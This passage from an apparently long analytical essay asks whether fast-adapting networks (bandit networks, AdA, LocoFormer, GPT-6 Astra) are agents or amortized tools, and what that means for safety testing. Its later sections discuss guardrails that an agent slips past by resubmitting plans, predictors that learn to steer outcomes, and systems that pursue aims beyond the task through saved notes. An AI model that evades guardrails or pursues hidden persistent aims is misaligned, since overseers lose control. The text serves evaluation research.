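The bandit table is a small version of this machine that anyone with a computer can build. It selects the same arms as a player who compares the consequences of pulling each one. Someone who extends Block's argument to agency can say that only the player is an agent, but under a definition based on behavior, either both are agents or neither is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. The bandit table offers some support for examining behavior more closely, since it has no entry for a 21st pull, while a real player could continue. But the tally in the two-step task works for any number of trials without looking ahead, so a limited range can't be the whole difference between a planner and a fixed rule.

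In practice, lookup tables soon become impossible. The ARC-AGI-3 grid allows

$$16^{64\times 64}\approx 10^{4932}$$

different screens, far too many to list. Success in many unfamiliar games is therefore evidence about a model's internal processing. It rules out a list of answers, but not a compact rule that never compares consequences.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that you have to choose a frame of reference before you can say whether a system is an agent. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal. The observer has to choose a frame before applying any of them.

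GPT-6 Astra's boundary may or may not include the harness that preserves its reasoning, and its ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on that harness. Whether GPT-6 Astra is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, a limit that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their method. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Adaptation raises the same issue as π and π_m. Abel and colleagues explain that a fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does.

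They call these choices arbitrary, but also suggest looking for principles to guide them, such as predictive power. Choosing a frame doesn't determine the result, though. Once an observer decides that the policy is π_m and the goal is reward, an experiment can show that the bandit networks adapt when a different arm gives the reward and that the guide-following agent doesn't adapt when its guide misleads it.

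Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behavior or from inside a network. If a mouse runs to some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. Each new test can rule out some of these goals, but others will remain. The guide-following agent poses the same difficulty, because "stay with the guide" and "go where the guide went" predict the same movements until the guide disappears.

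They also show that MEG can fail when the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every choice then serves the supposed goal of reaching the black hole equally well, so a mouse that wants to reach it behaves no differently from one that moves at random.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be detected inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a probe to identify each network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance, which they explain by arguing that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways.

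This is good evidence against a universal goal detector, but weaker evidence about any one of the seven systems. The networks were classifiers that took no actions, and the probe had to find a pattern common to hundreds of them. Bush and colleagues studied a single Sokoban network and changed its route by changing its activity. So researchers may be able to identify a plan or goal in one network even if it would look completely different in another.

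### Whether the two readings are compatible

A network that adapts in context could be both amortized and an agent under the behavioral definitions, so the dispute may rest on a false choice. Those definitions depend on what the network's behavior is sensitive to, whereas amortization concerns when a computation took place.

Under any of these definitions, showing that a network is amortized does not show that it isn't an agent. The tally player in the two-step task, for example, follows a rule that could have been computed in advance, during training, but its choices still depend on which end state is rewarded. For Butlin, amortization and agency even go together, since a network becomes a minimal agent through the training that shaped its policy.

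Definitions that depend on a system's internal workings complicate the proposal. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a system outcome-directed if its behavior has the right pattern, and goal-directed only if real internal representations produce that behavior. An amortized network can easily be outcome-directed, but whether it is also goal-directed depends on what it learned in training. If it learned to plan, it compares consequences when it chooses, and the agency and amortized-inference readings are both correct. If it learned a rule that makes the comparison unnecessary, it may have no counterfactual model, in which case it isn't an agent under Davoody Beni's definition.

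Shea adds that agents need ways to keep their actions from undermining one another. For example, a person at a buffet weighs the food against what friends will think. Most of the seven systems learned from a single reward or score, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether they could balance competing goals.

The most serious objection is that the timing of a computation limits what it can respond to, even if we consider only behavior. Suppose a task has 30 features with two possible values each, and the best action depends on all of them. A list of answers prepared in advance needs 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion. A system that knows how each feature affects the outcome can work out the answer when it needs it, including for combinations that never came up in training. Finding new ways to reach a goal when circumstances change is much of what people mean by agency. If amortization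 removes that ability, the two readings conflict after all.

The objection works against a system that has stored answers. In the two-step task, a planner and a fixed-rule player can make all the same choices until the transitions swap. The planner can then switch actions, while the fixed-rule player keeps choosing the worse one. The objection is weaker when the system has stored a method for finding answers. AdA, for example, works out new combinations of hidden rules, and regression transformers trained on enough tasks can solve new ones that lie between their training tasks.

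A system that computes at the moment of choice can also be inflexible. A planner fails after the swap if its frozen weights contain a transition map that it can't revise. In both cases, flexibility depends on which assumptions the system can change from experience. The agency and amortized inference readings are therefore compatible but not independent. Amortization doesn't settle whether a network is an agent, but it does suggest that the network will stop behaving like one when it meets a kind of change that its training left out and its learned method can't handle.

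### The seven cases side by side

The table's adaptation column follows Kenton and colleagues, with the policy taken as π_m. The prediction column follows Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues, the minimal agency column follows Butlin, and the column on looking ahead follows Butlin and Davoody Beni. A system can pass one test and fail another. For example, the maze transformer adapts to the reward's location but didn't learn from the effects of its actions, while the guide-following agent learned from the effects of its own actions but doesn't adapt when following the guide loses it points.

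| System | Adapts when its actions have different effects | A goal predicts its behavior | Learned from the effects of its outputs | Compares consequences before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit networks | Yes, when a different arm pays | Yes, but so does a counting rule | Yes, at least where exploring pays | No evidence |
| Two-step network | When a different end state pays; untested for swapped transitions | Yes, but so does a tally | Yes | No evidence |
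| AdA | Yes, for hidden rules of familiar kinds | Yes, with no simple mechanical rival known | Yes | Unknown |
| Maze transformer | Yes, when the record shows the reward elsewhere | Yes, but in open grids so does following a bearing | No, it learned from correct answers | Not at the moment of choice |
| Regression transformers | No, their predictions affect nothing they see | Only the goal of accurate prediction | No | No |
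| Guide-following agent | To the guide's route, but not to lost points | Following does; earning points does only with honest guides | Yes | No evidence |
| Language models in ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, across unfamiliar games | Yes | Probably | Yes, when they write search programs; unclear for the network alone |

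## Consequences for telling tools from agents

Safety arguments use "tool" and "agent" in a more practical sense than the definitions in the previous section. The distinction depends on whether an AI system's output affects the world only through a person, and whether the system could have any reason to mislead that person. Fast adaptation has less to do with either question than one might expect.

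### What the distinction was for

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, a nonprofit that warned about AI systems with harmful goals. He thought it had neglected a safer kind of system, such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

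Karnofsky, as quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes two programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, while the agent carries out the action. Most software keeps calculation and execution separate, so Karnofsky expected that even a very general AI could run as a tool, with no reason to trick anyone.

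Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents doesn't depend on whether a system adapts. Google Maps finds a new route when traffic changes, and it is still a tool. It also searches through alternatives when it chooses a route, so decision-time planning doesn't make a system an agent in his sense either.

Branwen replied that tools would lose out to agents. If human checks take up a fraction h of a process's time, automating everything else can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/h. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can therefore at most double its speed without removing them. Agents should also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can match any tool.

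The argument about speed is strong, but Branwen also counts choosing which parts of the input to read and how long to compute as actions by a network. Every transformer in the earlier sections takes such "actions", which may improve performance but don't prevent a person from saying no.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to picturing very capable AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed a large collection of services as the alternative. In Rohin Shah's summary of the report, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service may act without approval, so an agent that plays one episode of a game at a time qualifies. When a reader raised Branwen's argument, Shah answered that some services could work on improving others, but still expected integrated systems to outperform collections of services at most tasks.

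Part of Drexler's case is that a service can be highly competent without learning while in use. Shah objected that people worry about systems that do learn or plan in use, which can happen after learn-to-learn training or when a policy has external memory. AdA and GPT-6 Astra both fit that description, so freezing their weights doesn't make them the kind of service Drexler had in mind.

### A controller that learns to walk on its knees

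In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer to control walking and rolling robots without giving it any description of the robot's body. They used reinforcement learning on about 100,000 randomly generated robots in simulation, with two or four legs and sometimes wheels. The reward combined terms shared by all the robots with others specific to the body type. The shared terms rewarded staying upright and following a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalized jerky or wasteful movement. The controller kept its memory when a robot fell and began another attempt, as in RL².

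The team tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on, scoring progress toward a goal from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while controllers trained on each specific robot averaged 0.99. A version that received measurements of the body but remembered only 64 time steps scored 0.78. An ordinary recurrent network scored 0.37, and such networks had also failed in AdA's world.

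When the team locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling when they released the wheels. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds (tens of seconds, according to a caption) before it began swinging its thighs widely enough to move. Training had included no three-legged robots or amputations.

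All of this fits the amortized reading. Liu and colleagues describe the skill as identifying the task and then adapting control to it. The controller's internal activity starts out similar for four humanoid robots and separates into a distinct cluster for each within five seconds. They also calculate that training took 500 times as much computation as a specialist needs, or 0.005 times as much per robot.

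Yet the controller fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it responds to changes in what its actions do. Its response to the locked wheels is better evidence of this than anything the two-step network did. But that response gives no reason to fear that the controller will deceive its operator, because the controller can only set target positions for joints and its reward depends on how the robot moves.

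Engineers have long built controllers that compensate for disturbances, and in some newer ones the inference is easy to see. *CoRMA* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that inserts pegs, meshes gears and threads nuts. A transformer reads recent forces and movements and estimates six quantities, including whether contact has begun and whether the part has jammed. A policy then acts on these estimates. The arm therefore adapts within an attempt, and six numbers summarize what it has inferred. On the real arm, the controller succeeded in 11 of 22 attempts with pegs, 13 of 20 with gears and 16 of 27 with nuts. A standard controller succeeded in 3 of 24, 5 of 20 and none of 20, although it had done better with pegs and gears in simulation.

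Adaptation is weak evidence of agency because bounded systems also adapt when their training varies enough. Suppose 95% of systems with long-term goals adapt quickly, as do 80% of bounded controllers trained on varied tasks. An evaluator who starts with even odds and sees fast adaptation should raise the probability of a long-term goal only to 54%. Failure to adapt is more informative and would lower it to 20%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever adaptation is common in both groups.

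### Three systems compared

Four features are closer to what the safety arguments were about. Goal flexibility is the range of goals that one set of weights can serve. Response to consequences is how the system responds when the effects of its actions or the value of outcomes change. Time horizon is how far in the future a result can be and still affect a choice, and persistence is what remains after a task ends.

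| Feature | LocoFormer | AdA | GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal flexibility | Speeds and turning rates set by an operator | Hundreds of goals in a small formal language | Goals stated in words; works out what wins each game |
| Response to consequences | Changes gait when a joint or wheel stops working | Tries out hidden rules and reuses what worked | Revises its ideas about the rules; compares routes with programs it writes |
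| Time horizon | Seconds | Minutes | A game with several levels |
| Persistence | Only what its memory window holds | None after the experimenters clear its memory | Depends on what the harness stores |

In the example configuration that Liu and colleagues give for LocoFormer, six layers and segments of 128 time steps let information travel back at most 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second. A robot with a broken knee doesn't need to remember the moment it broke, because every stride provides new evidence of the damage, but nothing would renew its memory of an aim unrelated to walking.

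LocoFormer is an agent by Karnofsky's wording, because it carries out its own commands and nobody could approve 50 of them a second. It fits better in Drexler's category, as a bounded service with direct access to motors, so an evaluator should worry mainly about a robot falling on someone.

AdA is also a bounded service, but a less clear example because it accepts far more goals and has to discover how to reach them. Even if someone connected it to a stream of tasks and stopped clearing its memory, it would forget everything after about four minutes.

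Whether GPT-6 Astra is a tool or an agent depends on how it is deployed. When it plays a single game with a fixed set of moves and a clear end, it is doing a bounded job. The same weights could also work on an open-ended assignment, in a harness that saves notes between sessions and passes commands to other computers. The system could then read a note about an unfinished aim and act on it a week later. That deployment is an agent in the sense that worried Karnofsky's opponents, and fast adaptation makes it better at getting around obstacles. Adaptation should therefore count most toward classifying a system as an agent when the system already has an open-ended assignment, memory between sessions and the ability to act on other computers.

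### Whether amortized systems are safer

Beren Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers have different safety properties. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find an action unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the quantity it maximizes. An amortized optimizer generalizes from solutions found in training, so its developers can also make it safer through the data. Its behavior should stay close to what it did before, and sudden jumps in ability should be less likely.

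Millidge illustrates the limit with a request for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. If a language model trained on internet text from 2022 models its data well, it will produce what people in 2022 might have written as speculation. A better model of the same data would only do this more faithfully. More computation should then improve safety if the data make harmful outputs unlikely. The remaining danger is that the network generalizes badly.

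In a postscript, Millidge grants that amortized training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network, but considers this difficult for networks with a fixed number of computing steps and no recurrence. One reader objected that this was the post's main exception and should not have been left to a postscript. Another answered that nobody knows what design a direct optimizer needs. Others pointed out that a language model reads its own output, which gives it a kind of recurrence, and that people can build planners on top of such models.

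These objections look stronger now than when the readers made them. The Sokoban network learned to extend and compare routes from reward alone, and GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that search for routes. "Amortized" correctly describes how both systems were trained, but we can't infer from it any useful limit on what they compute later.

Another objection is that almost any behavior can be described as modeling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system benign. Suppose a developer has a program that scores answers but overrates confident falsehoods. The developer can generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train a network until its first answer scores highly. The first method searches when answering and the second searches during training, but both favor confident falsehoods.

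In reinforcement learning, developers can use extra computation to gather more experience rather than to fit a fixed dataset better, and that experience may include harmful strategies that earn reward. The trained network can then repeat these strategies without any search. Readers also doubted that measurements on familiar data can predict errors on unfamiliar data, since no one can list all the ways a situation might be new.

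A system can also be a tool or an agent whether it optimizes directly or relies on amortized computation. Google Maps optimizes directly but leaves the decision to the driver, while LocoFormer uses skill amortized during training and acts without waiting for a person to decide. Millidge's claim remains useful for systems that do little computation per decision and were trained on a well-understood range of tasks, because their past behavior then indicates fairly well how they will behave. The agent that followed a misleading guide fit much of that description but still did badly. Millidge expected future systems to be mostly amortized hybrids but acknowledged being uncertain about this.

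### What a test before release can miss

The 2020 forum dispute over bandits raised a problem for any safety guarantee that depends on a system lacking some ability. A system that can learn new tasks, not just locate ones it already knows, may gain the missing ability after testing.

A system's policy includes its memory, which is easy to overlook when the weights are frozen, because the file that testers examined is identical to the one in use. Testers usually observe π(a | m₀, o), where m₀ is an empty or short memory, while users later encounter π(a | m_t, o), where m_t holds everything since the start. Certifying the weights therefore doesn't cover the system's behavior with every memory it might acquire.

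LocoFormer shows how much a few seconds can matter. A tester who watched the robot with shortened legs for five seconds would have recorded that it couldn't walk. In another trial, Liu and colleagues made a four-legged robot balance on its rear legs, with no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third. One could argue that the controller merely located an unusual body within a very broad family it had already learned, but the tester's report would still be wrong.

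GPT-6 Astra's scores in its two harnesses showed that the setup matters as well as the time. A developer who tests a model with one memory system and releases it with a better one has tested a different adaptive system from the one users get.

### Scientist AI and the step from prediction to control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the benefits of capable AI without building agents, through a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. The other would answer questions by estimating probabilities across those theories, so it could express uncertainty when several fit. Calculating these probabilities exactly over all theories is impossible in practice, so the proposal relies on neural networks that learn to approximate them, which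 is amortized inference.

Bengio and colleagues propose three main uses for Scientist AI. It could speed up research by helping scientists form and test hypotheses. It could act as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. It could also help researchers build more capable AI safely. The design aims to leave out persistent goals and awareness of the system's own situation.

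Amortized inference alone doesn't keep the system from becoming an agent. Suppose it can estimate the probability of some result G after an action a, given the data D. Anyone can then add one line of code that selects

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\,P\left(G\mid \mathrm{do}(a),D\right)$$

and carries out the answer. The predictor's weights stay the same, but the combined system now chooses actions for their consequences. The planner in the two-step task did just this when it compared 0.66 with 0.34. If the program repeats the calculation after each result and nobody approves the actions, the amortized predictor has become the world model of an agent.

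Selection also makes the predictor's errors more dangerous. If 100 actions each have a 50% chance of success, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the action that looks best will appear to have about a 75% chance, even though the estimates are right on average. A guardrail has a similar problem if an agent can keep submitting new plans. If it misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting resubmissions would therefore add protection that the guardrail's average accuracy can't provide.

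Training can also push a predictor toward controlling what it predicts. It is safest to score the predictor only on how well it explains data it could not have influenced. For example, a forecaster's published forecasts might decide whether depositors flee a bank. If it gives a 50% chance of failure and the bank then fails half the time, its average logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If it gives 99% and causes a panic in which the bank fails 99% of the time, the penalty falls to 0.06. Training on such outcomes would reward forecasts that make the world more predictable. Branwen mentions a related worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a question-answering system might simplify the world to make its questions easier.

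CoRMA keeps inference separate from control by training the estimator to match labels from the simulator, then freezing it before tuning the policy that uses its estimates. Rewards for inserting a peg therefore could not teach the estimator to report a jam just because that report led to a useful movement. Separate training keeps these rewards from biasing the estimates, but the arm still acts on them, so the whole system can remain a tool only if there is a limit on what it does with them.

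Bengio and colleagues also need the network's probabilities to be close to correct. The regression experiments give some reason for caution, since those transformers learned a predictor other than the best one for their training tasks. That predictor happened to work well on new tasks, but a guardrail can't rely on that happening.

### Tests for an evaluator

An evaluator should begin by checking that the task requires adaptation at all. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, show that changing hidden conditions at random doesn't guarantee this. They measure "predictive headroom",

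$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a)$$

which is how much knowing the hidden condition θ would improve a prediction of the next state s′ for someone who already sees the current state s and action a. In a grid with a hidden wind, the winds differed by 0.87 nats on average across the whole grid. Where a randomly moving player actually went, knowing the wind added only 0.08, because the player's position already showed which way it had been blown. Moving the player to a random place every two steps raised the figure to 0.72.

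If headroom is low, success gives little evidence that the system infers anything from its history. If headroom is high, the evaluator can clear the memory or replace it with the history of a different task. If performance then falls, the evaluator can conclude that the system adapts in context, but can't yet conclude anything about goals. The measure covers only predictions one step ahead. Smirnov and colleagues calculated it for random actions, so an evaluator has to recalculate it using the system's own actions.

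Tests of ability should use the memory, tools and permissions planned for release, and run for at least as long as the memory lasts. If scores level off, the evaluator can report a limit for that setup and kind of task. If scores are still rising when the test stops, the result is only a lower bound on ability. The evaluator should test again after any change to the harness.

The next step is to test the system on a kind of change that training left out, such as a new type of rule. If it adapts, the list of its training tasks would no longer be an adequate list of its abilities, and developers should keep monitoring it after release. If it fails, that supports restricting it to the conditions in which it passed. A failed test doesn't show that the system will fail safely, since the agent with the misleading guide kept all its skill.

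To find out what the system pursues, the evaluator can check that it understands the value signal and then run a devaluation test. If the system immediately changes its action in an appropriate way, on a combination absent from training, that is good evidence of goal-directed control. If it keeps acting as before, the evaluator should treat its behavior as a habit and look for situations where it does damage.

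Adaptation benchmarks rarely test how far ahead a system plans or whether its aims persist across tasks, so these need separate tests. Developers could offer the system a small loss now for a larger gain later, lengthen the delay, and place some of the gains after the task has officially ended. They could also interrupt a job, start an unrelated one, and see whether the system uses its notes to return to the old aim. If it never accepts the loss or returns to the old aim across many varied trials, that supports treating this deployment as a bounded service. If it gives up reward on its present task to advance an aim beyond that task, developers should treat it as an agent even if it adapts slowly, with narrow permissions and required approval for consequential actions.

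Researchers who can inspect the network should also look for representations of future actions and alter them, as others did with the Sokoban player. If the network's choices change to match, the researchers have evidence of planning and perhaps a way to monitor it. Finding nothing would not justify removing a safeguard, because the search may have missed a plan stored in an unfamiliar form or written in the system's notes.
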